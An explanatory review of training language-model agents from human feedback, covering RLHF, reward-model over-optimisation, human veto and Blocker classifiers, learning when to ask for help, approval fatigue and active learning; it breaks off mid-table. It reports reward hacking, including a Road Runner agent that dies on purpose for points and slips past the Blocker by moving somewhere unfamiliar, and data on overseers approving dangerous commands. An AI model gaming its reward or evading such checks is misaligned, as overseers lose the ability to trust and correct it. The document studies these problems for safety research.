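# Training language-model agents from feedback, safely and with little data

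## Why training an agent from feedback is costly and risky

A language-model agent is a language model that works on a task over several steps by calling tools, such as a web browser, a code editor or an email account, and reading the results. For example, an agent asked to fix a bug might open a few files, change a line, run the program, read the error message and try again. An episode is one complete attempt at a task, from the instruction to the last action. The agent's policy is the rule that gives a probability to every possible next output at each step. The model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, determine this policy.

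Developers improve agents with reinforcement learning. The agent attempts a task many times, each attempt earns a numerical score called the reward, and the training procedure changes the agent's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The rules of chess determine who won, but nobody has a formula for a good reply to an angry customer, so developers have to ask people to score replies, which is slow and expensive. During training, the agent also acts before anyone has judged its actions, and some of them may do harm.

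### How the standard method works

When developers have no formula for scoring answers, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) learns one from people's choices. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences and use them to train a reward model, a second model that predicts human judgements. Finally, they have the language model generate answers, score them with the reward model, and use reinforcement learning to raise the scores.

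A human judgement is one item of feedback from a person: a comparison, a score, a comment, a correction or a veto. RLHF relies mostly on comparisons, in which a person sees two answers, or two stretches of an agent's behaviour, and picks the better one. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, chose comparisons because people gave them more consistently than absolute scores. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952, links such choices to scores:

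P(A ≻ B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

Here P(A ≻ B) is the probability that a person prefers A to B, r(A) and r(B) are the reward model's scores for the two, and exp is the exponential function. Only the difference between the scores matters. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of three points about 95%. Chess ratings work on a similar principle. When A and B are stretches of behaviour with several steps, r(A) is the sum of the scores of the steps. Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable, which means making this loss as small as possible:

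L(r) = − Σ log P(preferred ≻ rejected)

The sum Σ runs over all comparisons collected so far. A comparison adds a lot to the loss when the reward model assigned a high probability to the wrong choice.

The last step usually relies on a policy gradient, a rule for the direction in which to move the weights:

∇J = E[ (R − b) · Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | hₜ) ]

J is the average reward that the policy earns, and ∇J is the change in the weights that raises J fastest. E stands for an average over episodes, and R is the reward of one episode. The baseline b is often the average reward of several attempts at the same task. In the last term, π(aₜ | hₜ) is the probability that the policy π gives to the output aₜ at step t, given the history hₜ of everything before it. An update makes all the outputs in an episode more likely if the episode's reward is above b, and less likely if it is below. The rule is on-policy,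 meaning that it needs episodes produced by the current version of the model. The agent therefore has to produce new episodes after each update, which is a large part of why training takes so many.

A policy that chases reward freely drifts towards outputs unlike anything the reward model saw in training. Developers therefore often add a KL penalty, a charge for moving away from a reference model π₀, usually the model as it stood before reinforcement learning:

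maximise E[r(x, y)] − λ · KL(π ‖ π₀)

KL(π ‖ π₀) = E[log π(y | x) − log π₀(y | x)]

In these formulas, x is the task, y is the answer or episode, and λ sets how strongly the policy is penalized for drifting from where it started. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they become more different. The problem has an exact solution, in which π(y | x) is proportional to π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/λ). *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses this solution in its experiments. The trained policy is the old one with its probabilities reweighted. One extra point of reward multiplies an answer's weight by exp(1/λ), so a low λ lets the reward model's scores dominate and a high λ keeps the policy close to where it started.

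### Three costs to keep low together

To bring an agent to a given level of skill, a developer wants to keep three numbers low at the same time: the episodes run, the human judgements collected, and the harmful actions the agent takes during and after training. This working statement of the problem does not come from any single paper.

A method can keep one of these low while another stays high. For instance, data efficiency can mean performance gained per human judgement or per episode, and a reward model improves the first by letting the agent run through many episodes that no person looks at. Reducing one can also increase another. An agent that sticks to familiar actions does less damage but learns more slowly, so it needs more episodes. Having a person check every doubtful action before it happens reduces harm but requires many more judgements.

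In an illustrative example with round, invented numbers, a developer updates an agent's weights 500 times, and for each update the agent attempts 64 tasks, 16 times each. That makes 500 × 64 × 16 = 512,000 episodes. If a reviewer needs ten minutes to follow one episode properly, reviewing all of them would take about 85,000 hours, or some 47 years of full-time work at 1,800 hours a year. It would also stall the training, because each update would have to wait for about 170 hours of reviewing.

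So the developer has people review a random 1% of episodes, which is 5,120 episodes and about 850 hours. Suppose they find no harm. If a share p of all episodes is harmful, the chance of finding none in n random ones is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops below 5% once p exceeds roughly 3/n (the rule of three). With n = 5,120, the 95% upper bound on p is about 0.06%, which still allows for about 300 harmful episodes over the whole run.

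Reviewing 10% would cut the figure to about 30 and take about 8,500 hours. The calculation is also valid only if reviewers recognise harm whenever they see it. If they miss half of it, finding no harm in a 1% sample is compatible with about 600 harmful episodes. The review also comes after the agent has sent the email or deleted the file.

### When the reward model stops being a good guide

A reward model allows a small number of judgements to be used to score many episodes. It is also a proxy reward, an automatic score used in place of what people want. According to Goodhart's law, an adage from economics, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In RLHF, the proxy reward and the true quality of the answers typically rise together at first. Later, the proxy reward keeps rising while quality falls, which researchers call over-optimisation. A related problem, reward hacking,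 occurs when a policy scores well by exploiting a flaw in the reward instead of doing the task as intended.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the point at which further optimisation against a proxy reward model starts to lower the true score. Measuring this with people would have required a huge number of labels, so they replaced the human judge with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. They used the gold model to label pairs of answers, trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels, and optimised policies against the proxies while tracking the gold score.

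One of their test questions was a riddle: what is full of holes but still holds water? When the policy wrote ten answers, the one with the highest proxy score was "A sponge". With a hundred answers to choose from, the winner was a passage about a tornado full of sharp debris. Its proxy score was almost four times as high, and its gold score was well below that of the sponge. Single questions are noisy, and this one recovers when the number of answers reaches 30,000, but averages over many questions follow a smooth curve. For reinforcement learning Gao and colleagues fitted it with

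R(d) = d(α − β log d), where d = √KL(π ‖ π₀)

R is the gain in gold score and d measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point. The coefficient α describes how well optimisation pays at first, and β how quickly the reward model's errors eat up the gain. A little calculus puts the peak at d = exp(α/β − 1). The gain is back to zero at about 2.7 times that distance, and a policy trained beyond it is worse than the one the developer started with. (The formula fails very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.)

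A simpler method, best-of-n sampling, leaves the model's weights unchanged, generates n answers and picks the one with the highest proxy score. The true reward follows R(d) = d(α − βd). Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted their later results up to n = 60,000.

In the reinforcement-learning runs, larger reward models allowed the policy to go further and reach a higher peak, because β shrank as the reward model grew while α stayed nearly constant. Reward models of every size did little better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Above that threshold, all of them improved with more data, the larger ones generally faster. Going over the same comparisons four times made no difference to the gold score, whereas four times as many fresh comparisons helped substantially. A bigger reward model did not lower the threshold by much,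 so it may not help a developer who has only a few hundred judgements. Gao and colleagues mention, however, that other internal results contradicted this finding about size and the threshold.

They had no clean formula for the effect of the number of comparisons. Aouad and colleagues propose one. In their theoretical model the gain in true reward can be at most

σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where M is the number of comparisons, K is the allowed KL divergence, σ is the spread of true quality among possible answers, and p is the share of those answers that are relevant to a given task. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. With few comparisons there is no point in letting the policy drift far, and ten times as many comparisons justify raising K by only about 2.3. In experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, a curve in √(log M) accounted for 95 to 99% of the variation. For the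 smallest reward models a curve in log M fitted about equally well, so the exact shape remains open. Both fitted far better than M or √M, and both imply steeply falling returns: √(log M) grows by about 40% while M grows 500-fold.

That result may be less discouraging than it looks. The theorem assumes that someone picks the pairs in advance, without knowing which answers are good, so it leaves open how many judgements a better choice of comparisons could save. The paper also lists tests with human preferences and with actual policy training as future work.

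The obvious defences against over-optimisation help less than one might hope. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty worked like stopping training early. The policy moved less far from its starting point, but its gold score at any given distance was no better. They suspect this result depends on training settings. Methods that train the policy directly on comparisons, with no separate reward model, also over-optimise. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that the same formula fits these methods well, although a simple quadratic in d fits about as well.

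Collecting fresh feedback during training looks more promising. If a developer splits the training into k rounds and trains a new reward model on new comparisons in each round, the formula predicts an extra gain of β · d · log k. This assumes that α and β stay the same from round to round, which Gao and colleagues did not test. They studied only single answers to written prompts, with a model judging the answers in place of people. They also warn that their laws may not hold for systems that can deliberately manipulate the reward model, which theirs could not.

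### How the problem took shape

Researchers described the shortage of oversight and the danger of exploration before language-model agents existed. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) uses the example of a robot that cleans an office. The robot's true objective might be how satisfied the user would be after inspecting the result for a few hours. Nobody can spend hours on every training example, so the developer relies on quicker checks, such as whether any dirt is visible, which a robot can pass by sweeping the mess under the rug. The paper uses the term "scalable oversight" for the problem of training an agent well with limited human attention. It suggests combining rare, thorough evaluations with frequent, imperfect ones, and having the agent request an evaluation when it would be most useful.

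The same paper also discusses safe exploration, which means trying new actions during learning without causing unacceptable harm. Engineers can program a robot helicopter to climb whenever it gets too close to the ground, because they can foresee a crash. This approach fails when there are too many possible disasters to list. Having a person check risky actions brings back the first problem, because the agent may take too many of them, or take them too fast, for anyone to judge.

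A year later Christiano and colleagues used a small amount of human feedback to train agents that controlled simulated robots and played Atari games without access to the true reward. People compared pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and took three to five seconds on average per pair. With 700 comparisons, the agents nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward in all eight robotics tasks. The Atari agents, with 5,500 comparisons, matched or beat the ordinary method in some games but never got past the first level of Qbert. A simulated robot also learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, collected in under an hour, and it is unclear how anyone would write a reward for backflips by hand.

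People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agents' interactions with their environments. The researchers estimated that, at that rate, the human labour for an Atari game cost about 36 dollars at the US minimum wage, compared with 25 dollars for computing. They concluded that reducing feedback further would bring diminishing returns.

They also found that the timing of the feedback matters. When they collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the reward model captured only part of the task. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but didn't try to win any, so rallies went on indefinitely. The remedy is to keep collecting comparisons as the agent's behaviour changes, which limits how early a developer can stop paying for them.

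In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) turned the method into a research programme and listed the problems that could defeat it. One was that a reward model might need more feedback to become accurate enough than a realistic budget allows. They suggested that agents that had already learned broad human concepts, such as fairness and cooperation, might need much less. Another problem was unacceptable outcomes. In a simulation the worst case is a restart, but a personal assistant with a real account can send an email that it should never have written. The agent has to learn about such outcomes without causing them, which it cannot do by ordinary trial and error.

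Later surveys added more detail than solutions. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, by Casper and colleagues (2023), sorted the difficulties by whether they arise in the human feedback, the reward model or the policy. *AI Alignment* (2023) traced the oversight problem to the high cost of frequent human evaluation and to behaviour too complex to evaluate easily. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, by Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024), listed agents among 18 foundational challenges and noted that they may keep learning for as long as they are in use. Such an agent's behaviour can drift from what its developer tested before release, so the need for judgements continues as long as the agent keeps learning.

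*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes progress on scalable oversight in limited settings but finds no documented case of a leading AI company using such protocols in production.

### Why agents are harder to train than chatbots

A chatbot episode can be as short as a question and an answer, and a person can judge by reading two answers and picking one. An agent's episode may run to dozens of tool calls, and the person has to work out what the agent did before deciding whether it did it well. Christiano and colleagues found that judging time grew roughly in proportion to the length of a clip, once clips were long enough for the viewer to understand the situation. Their 5,500 Atari comparisons took around five hours. At ten minutes per episode and two episodes per comparison, the same number would take more than 1,800 hours. Their conclusion that human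 labour costs about as much as computing was based on two-second clips, so it doesn't carry over to episodes this long.

Long episodes also make each judgement less informative. In the policy-gradient formula, a single number R multiplies the term for every step. Suppose an agent makes 80 tool calls and fails because of a mistake in the third. The update lowers the probability of all 80, including the 79 correct ones, and the bad call stands out only when updates are averaged over many episodes. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. Leike and colleagues saw an advantage in having people judge only outcomes, since that leaves credit assignment to the learning algorithm, but the algorithm then needs more episodes. Some outcomes also take time to become clear. A change to a company's accounts may look correct for months before an error shows up, so a reviewer who scores it on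 the day it is made can only guess whether it is right.

Training an agent can also cause side effects. An agent with a live email account that attempts the same task 16 times may send 16 emails, whereas a chatbot that gives 16 bad answers to the same question only adds text to a log file and uses some computing. Leike and colleagues made a related point when they contrasted a single robot arm with an agent that can reach the whole internet through a browser. They argued that an agent is harder to align the more it can affect. Developers can train the agent in a simulated environment instead, but the simulation may leave out the things that make an action harmful.

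For some tasks, a developer needs almost no human judgements. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which Lambert describes as the newest main stage in training language models, a program checks the result and supplies the reward. For example, it compares an answer in mathematics with the known solution, or runs unit tests, which are short programs that check whether a piece of code does what it should. In the example with 512,000 episodes, automatic checks would save 85,000 hours of scoring. Such savings matter because, by Lambert's account, training a language model often occupies tens to hundreds of people and costs millions of dollars in data and computing.

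Such checks exist only where someone can specify what counts as correct. A reply to a complaint or a plan for a family holiday has no test suite. Even for code, tests cover only what their author thought to check, so they are a proxy reward too. An agent can delete a folder that no test reads, pass every test, and still earn full reward.

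## A person who can block an action before it happens

One safeguard against harm during training is a person who stands between the agent and its tools and can block an action before it takes effect. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) carried out the first full test of this idea in *Trial without Error*. They wanted an agent to learn a task without a single catastrophe, even at the start of training. They defined a catastrophe as any action that the person overseeing the agent finds unacceptable under all circumstances.

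### Learning from vetoes

In the first phase of the method, a person sees each of the agent's actions before it reaches the game. If the action is catastrophic, the person sends a safe one to the game instead and gives the agent a negative reward. The system records every proposed action and whether the person blocked it. The researchers then use these records to train a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, to imitate the person's decisions. This classifier, called the Blocker, replaces the person and stays in place for as long as the agent runs. The researchers set it to block some harmless actions rather than let a catastrophic one through.

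Losing a life in an Atari game does no real harm, so the researchers had to decide what would count as a catastrophe. They chose moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, and dying on the first level in Road Runner. The overseer could prevent all of these at the last moment and needed no skill at the game. The researchers left out mistakes whose harm appears much later. For instance, a player who loses a point in Pong may have made the decisive error hundreds of frames earlier.

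Two of the authors served as the human overseers. A human watched each game for the first 4.5 hours of training, at reduced speed, and the Blocker then supervised another 12 to 24 hours at full speed. Agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With oversight, the agents in Pong and Space Invaders caused none and still played well. In Road Runner, the death rate fell from 50 to 1 per 10,000 frames.

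Road Runner went worse partly because there are more ways to die in it, and partly because an agent can score more points by dying. If it dies at the right moment, it repeats part of the first level, where it scores more than on the harder second level. An early version of the Blocker stopped the usual form of this trick. But after 16 million frames, the agent started running along the top edge of the screen into the right-hand corner and waiting there for the coyote. This position looked unlike the Blocker's training examples, and the death rate climbed almost to that of an unsupervised agent. The researchers then checked the 20,000 frames of training data, spent 20 minutes correcting the few labels that an attentive overseer had got wrong, and retrained the Blocker, which cut the death rate by a factor of 20.

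Saunders and colleagues also tried the easier option of punishing catastrophes without blocking them. The agents caused far fewer catastrophes than unsupervised ones but never stopped entirely. In Pong, the researchers traced the problem to catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of neural networks to lose old knowledge as they learn new things. Even after an agent had mastered the game, its probability of taking a catastrophic action kept moving between one in a billion and 30%, and it attempted about one catastrophe per 100 episodes. The attempts stopped only when the researchers switched off learning and made the agent always choose its most probable action, so an agent that keeps learning needs the Blocker permanently.

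The human work was at least reusable in Pong, where the same Blocker kept several other agents from causing any catastrophes, including one that the researchers had previously rewarded for causing them.

### The rarer the harm, the dearer the safeguard

Saunders and colleagues estimated the human time with a simple formula:

C = t × ρ × N

The total time a person spends watching is C = t × ρ × N, where t is the time needed to judge one action, ρ is the number of actions the person has to watch for each catastrophic one, and N is the number of catastrophic examples the Blocker needs. In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120, so C was about 4.4 hours.

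Overseeing Pong took little human time because the untrained agent blundered constantly. Once it had learned to avoid the bottom of the screen, after about 200,000 frames, ρ rose to around 100,000. Starting with an agent this careful, the researchers would have needed 110 days of uninterrupted watching to collect the same 120 examples. In Montezuma's Revenge, a game of many rooms where the player can fall off ledges, an agent might need 100 million frames to reach all the rooms with ledges, and a person would need at least a year to watch them.

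The formula gives a rough estimate of the human time the method would need for an agent with real tools. Suppose that 1 action in 10,000 is catastrophic and the Blocker needs 500 examples. A person then has to watch 5 million actions, which takes about 1,400 hours at one second each, or 14,000 hours if each command takes ten seconds to understand. Making the agent ten times safer beforehand multiplies the time by another ten. Random review after the fact also takes more work as harm becomes rarer. A sample of 5,120 episodes with no harmful ones was still consistent with about 300 harmful episodes overall. Developers would mostly want this blocking method for agents that are already fairly reliable, and those agents require the most watching.

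Some of the remedies that Saunders and colleagues suggested follow from the formula. A Blocker that learns from fewer examples lowers N, and an agent that seeks out catastrophes early, perhaps in a simulation, lowers ρ. An agent that learns faster can make the problem worse, because it stops producing catastrophic examples sooner. Another option is to let the person take a break while the agent is in familiar situations. The system then needs a way to determine when to call the person back, and it must not miss any new kind of catastrophe.

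### Teaching the agent when to ask

In the framework of Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, the agent itself learns when to call for help. They start with a trained agent and leave its weights alone. At each step this agent proposes an action, and a small additional policy decides whether to carry it out or ask first. At the same moment, the overseer decides whether to trust the agent or check on it. The two choices combine as follows:

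| | Overseer trusts | Overseer checks |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent acts** | The proposed action goes ahead | The proposed action goes ahead |
| **Agent asks** | The proposed action goes ahead | The overseer can replace the action or shut the agent down |

In Overman and Bayati's setup, the overseer can intervene only if the agent asks, so safety depends on the agent asking when it should. The person in the Atari experiments could block any action. Overman and Bayati chose this restriction to model situations in which a person cannot realistically force an intervention.

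Both players receive the same reward:

r = − λ · [unsafe action] − c₁ · [agent asks] − c₂ · [overseer checks]

Each bracket equals 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise. The penalty λ for an unsafe action is large, while the penalties c₁ for asking and c₂ for checking are small, so it is wasteful to ask every time and dangerous never to ask.

Overman and Bayati also proved when more autonomy for the agent does not hurt the human. Their theorem covers games in which each player's expected total reward V splits into a common part Φ and a private part U:

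V(agent) = Φ + U(agent)
V(human) = Φ + U(human)

A player's own choices cannot change that player's private part. Suppose the agent switches from asking to acting in some situation without lowering its expected reward. Its private part, U(agent), is unchanged, so Φ cannot have fallen. The human can then lose only if U(human) falls. The theorem rules this out by assuming that U(human) does not fall when the agent asks less, which the paper calls the ask-burden assumption. With a shared reward, both private parts are zero and the result is almost trivial, because whatever benefits one player benefits the other equally.

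The guarantee depends mostly on its assumptions. A person may well gain something from being asked, such as a better idea of what the agent is doing. The shared reward also requires someone to specify which actions are unsafe in every situation, and people need oversight largely because they can't write such a list. When the rewards differ, the guarantee weakens gradually. If each player's reward can deviate from a common one by up to κ per step, a move towards autonomy that benefits the agent can reduce the human's total discounted reward by at most 4κ/(1 − γ), where γ is the factor by which the game discounts each later step. With γ = 0.99 this is 400κ, so even small differences could add up to a large loss.

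The first experiment used a gridworld, a map of squares on which an agent moves one square at a time. After the agent had learned an efficient route to a goal, the researchers placed lava at three points along it. The simulated overseer could recognise lava but did not know the way, and corrected the agent by choosing a random safe move. Within 2,500 training iterations of 32 episodes each, the violation rate fell from about 15% to zero, and the share of steps at which the agent asked a question fell from about 50% to 28%. When the researchers made the overseer's penalty for checking ten times the agent's penalty for asking, the agent asked at about 40% of steps and the overseer checked at 32%, and there were still no violations.

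The second experiment used 144 scenarios from ToolEmu, a test set in which agents with emulated tools receive vague and potentially risky instructions. In one, a user asks the agent to give everyone invited to tonight's party access to a smart lock. The agent could let in the wrong people, or give guests permanent access because the user never says when the party ends. Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.5 turned each scenario into a small map of about ten states with two or three risky decisions. In the smart-lock scenario, an agent that asks only at the risky points scores about +21 on average, compared with about −18 for one that always asks and −32 for one that never asks.

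A language model played the human. It and the agent were both copies of Qwen3-30B, a model with about 30 billion parameters, with separately trained additions to their weights. After training on 114 scenarios, the agent asked the human at about 99% of risky points and 4% of safe ones in the remaining 30 scenarios. At the start, these rates were around 85% and 40 to 50%. The instructions already told the agent to ask when a task was ambiguous or risky, so training mainly taught it to stop asking unnecessary questions, although it also removed most of the agent's failures to ask at risky points.

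The experiment shows that two models can learn to coordinate, but not how a person would behave as the overseer. The rules guaranteed that a check at a risky point prevented the violation, and the simulated overseer never got tired. Some descriptions also nearly revealed the answer. For example, at the smart lock's second risky point, the agent could read that the user had given no end time. The agent also learned from penalties for unsafe actions, which is acceptable in an emulation but not with a real lock.

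### How many questions a careful learner needs

In theory, an agent can learn when to ask for help without first causing harm. Trial and error alone is not enough, because it cannot reveal which of two untried actions leads to disaster until the agent tries one. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) therefore gave the agent a mentor who, when asked, shows what they would do in the current situation.

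In their model, the agent faces T situations one after another. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent tries to maximise the product of these probabilities, which is its chance of getting through all T situations unharmed. It never observes the probabilities. It can, however, transfer what it learns between similar situations:

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

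Here μ(x, a) is the probability that action a avoids catastrophe in situation x, m(x) is the mentor's action in x, ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between two situations, and L is a constant. An action the mentor took in a similar situation is therefore almost as safe as the right action.

Plaut and colleagues proved that if a mentor's behaviour can be arbitrarily complicated, an agent that asks the mentor for help on a share of steps that shrinks to zero is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor is perfectly safe. The proof divides situations into many regions, where the mentor's answer in one region is useless in the others. An agent that asks too rarely has to guess in most regions. Each wrong guess adds a small risk of catastrophe, and over enough steps these risks add up to near certainty.

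The agent can do better if it knows that the mentor's rule belongs to a class of limited complexity. The proposed algorithm gives each candidate rule a weight. Occasionally, at random, it asks the mentor what to do and lowers the weights of rules that predicted the wrong action. Otherwise, it draws a rule according to the weights and considers the action that rule recommends. If the mentor has never recommended that action in a sufficiently similar situation, the agent asks the mentor before acting. As T grows, the agent's added risk compared with the mentor and the share of situations in which it asks both fall to zero.

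The number of questions is at most of the order of

T^((4n+1)/(4n+2))

where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Leaving out constants and a logarithmic factor, this gives 100,000 questions for a million situations if n = 1, and about 720,000 if n = 10. To halve the share of questions, the agent has to run 64 times as long in the first case and about 4 trillion times as long in the second. These are upper bounds for the worst case, so a practical agent may need far fewer. But a description of someone's mailbox has many more than ten dimensions, and for such an agent the bound promises hardly any savings.

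*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extended the theory to agents whose actions change the situations they meet later, with no resets and an unlimited number of possible states. The agent's average performance approaches the mentor's, and the share of steps on which it asks for help again falls to zero. The agent and the mentor start from the same state, and each is judged on the results of its own actions. An agent that does irreparable damage early on therefore counts as a failure even if it then does as well as it can, whereas some earlier definitions would have counted it as a success.

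Recent robotics work has returned to something closer to the Blocker. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes earlier systems in which people could take over from a learning robot but generally had to monitor it and decide for themselves when to step in. *UniIntervene++* instead has a second agent decide when to step in. This agent learns alongside the robot, chooses the corrective actions and decides when to return control. A person can still take over as a last resort.

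### Whether people read what they approve

All of these methods rely on a person carefully checking each action they judge. People who have to approve many requests may stop paying attention, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. By default, the company's coding agent, Claude Code, asked users for permission before it ran commands or changed files. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of these requests. Most of the requests were probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove that anyone was careless.

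In an experiment from the same announcement, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue accounts for the decline, but even testers who were still fresh missed roughly five out of six dangerous commands. An automated check, which does much the same job as the Blocker, stopped 89% of them, no matter when they appeared in the session. Anthropic published these numbers to support making that check the default. The testers also worked in a prepared environment where they had little to lose, and people may be more careful with their own files.

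Reports from actual use suggest that the problem also occurs outside the laboratory. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files and found that user review was a factor in 105. In 80 of these, users had let the agent take all actions without asking, because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request contained too little information for the user. For example, a command to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains.

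Fewer and clearer requests might help. Anthropic found that users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval, compared with 3% of requests for single actions. Users may read plans more carefully, or they may disagree with them more often. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes a prototype that an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, built before Anthropic released its automated check. In the prototype, a small model approved routine actions, about 90% of the total, and sent sensitive ones to a person. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) studies another approach, in which users write standing rules in plain language and the agent asks only when the rules leave a decision to the user.

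Careless approval does more damage when a model learns from it. If the reviewer in the earlier example caught only 13.6% of dangerous actions, collecting 500 vetoes would take about 10,000 hours instead of 1,400. More than 3,000 dangerous actions would go ahead in the meantime, and the Blocker would learn to treat them as safe. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) raises a similar concern about permission systems that adapt to a user's past decisions. Users may keep approving actions out of habit or to get on with their work, rather than because they trust the agent more.

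## Choosing which comparisons to ask people for

Comparing two answers that mean the same thing can take a person as long as comparing two that would teach the reward model something new. Active learning means choosing the examples from which a model will learn most. The limit that Aouad and colleagues proved does not determine how many judgements this could save.

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) reports an unusually large reduction in the number of comparisons needed. With fewer than 20,000, the team at Google DeepMind matched the result of standard training on 200,000. They updated the models continuously, added a small correction that keeps such training stable, and chose the comparisons using a reward model that estimates its own uncertainty.

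### Four training schedules

The team compared four algorithms. Each started from a version of Google's Gemma with about 9 billion parameters, which had been trained to follow instructions but had not yet gone through RLHF.

| Algorithm | Source of the answers | When the models change | Pair to compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | Starting model | Once, after all the comparisons | Two random answers |
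| Periodic | Latest retrained policy | Every 25,600 comparisons, from scratch | Two random answers |
| Online | Current policy | After every 64 comparisons | Two random answers out of sixteen |
| Information-directed exploration | Current policy | After every 64 comparisons | The most uncertain pair out of sixteen |

In offline training, the reward model never learns from the later policy's answers, which is the same weakness Christiano and colleagues found in Pong. Periodic training reduces the problem, but 200,000 comparisons already require about eight rounds of training from scratch. Shorter rounds work better but require more computing. The online algorithm avoids retraining from scratch by making small adjustments to the existing models after each batch.

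All four use similar update rules. The reward model learns in the standard way, with each comparison moving its weights to raise the Bradley-Terry probability of the choice the person made. The step for the policy, whose weights are θ, is

Δθ = (p(y ≽ y′ | x) − ½) · ∇ log π(y | x) − β · ∇KL(π̄ ‖ π)

Here p(y ≽ y′ | x) is the reward model's estimated probability that a person would prefer answer y to answer y′. An answer with an 80% chance of winning gets a signal of +0.3, and its rival gets −0.3. The second term is a KL penalty with weight β, measured against a reference model π̄ whose weights are a running average of the policy's past weights. Because the reference model changes with the policy, the penalty limits how fast the policy changes more than how far it eventually moves.

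People judge only about a quarter of the pairs the policy learns from. For each prompt, the online algorithm generates sixteen answers and asks for a comparison of two. It then updates the policy on those two and on the answers the reward model scores highest and lowest. Next, with no human judgement, it generates sixteen answers to each of 64 further prompts and trains on the two highest-scoring and the two lowest-scoring. Asghari and colleagues also tried updating the policy directly from the comparisons, without a reward model, but the results were not competitive.

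### A small constant that prevents collapse

Earlier online algorithms had a serious weakness. Performance rose for a while and then collapsed, which Asghari and colleagues call tanking. A developer can go back to a version of the policy from before the collapse, or delay the collapse with a lower learning rate, but in their experiments both remedies gave a worse final model. They instead added a small positive constant ε, the "affirmative nudge", to every signal:

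Δθ = (p(y ≽ y′ | x) − ½ + ε) · ∇ log π(y | x) − β · ∇KL(π̄ ‖ π)

The algorithm uses each pair in both orders, so without ε it pushes the weaker answer down as hard as it pushes the better one up. If ε is 0.05, for example, signals of +0.3 and −0.3 become +0.35 and −0.25.

Asghari and colleagues show the benefit but do not explain it. A likely reason is that lowering an answer's probability, unlike raising it, doesn't determine which answers become more likely, and some of those may be nonsense. Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, had used a similar remedy. Worried that negative signals can cause unpredictable behaviour and abnormal outputs, they multiplied every negative reward by a constant below 1, and training became more stable.

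In the ordinary policy gradient, a constant added to every reward cancels out on average only if the answers are a random sample from the policy. Here the constant matters because the policy picks each next token (a word or part of a word) from its five most probable ones, and many of the pairs consist of the highest- and lowest-scoring answers. The constant probably keeps pulling probability back towards text that was already likely.

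### How the reward model finds a pair worth asking about

An ordinary reward model has a large backbone, which turns a prompt and an answer into a list of numbers, and a small head, which turns those numbers into a score. A single score doesn't show how much evidence supports it. Asghari and colleagues therefore added 100 more heads, together called an ensemble. These increase the number of parameters by well under 5%.

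Each extra head contains two small networks with random starting weights, one fixed and one trained on the comparisons. Where there are many relevant comparisons, the trained network learns to offset the fixed network's random output, so the heads make similar predictions. The predictions vary more where relevant comparisons are few, because the random differences remain. Their spread therefore measures how much is still uncertain given the comparisons so far.

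To choose a question, the policy writes sixteen answers to a prompt, which makes 120 possible pairs. For each pair, every head predicts the probability that a person would prefer the first answer. The algorithm computes the variance of these 100 predictions, meaning their average squared distance from their mean, and asks about the pair for which it is largest:

(y*, y′*) = argmax Var_Z [ p(y ≽ y′ | x, Z) ]

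Z is the head's index, from 1 to 100. After 64 choices, the algorithm updates the backbone and the main head, which provides the scores for training the policy. It then holds the backbone fixed and updates the 100 extra heads separately.

The following invented example uses four heads in place of 100:

| Pair | Head 1 | Head 2 | Head 3 | Head 4 | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear winner | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.0002 |
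| Known tie | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.0002 |
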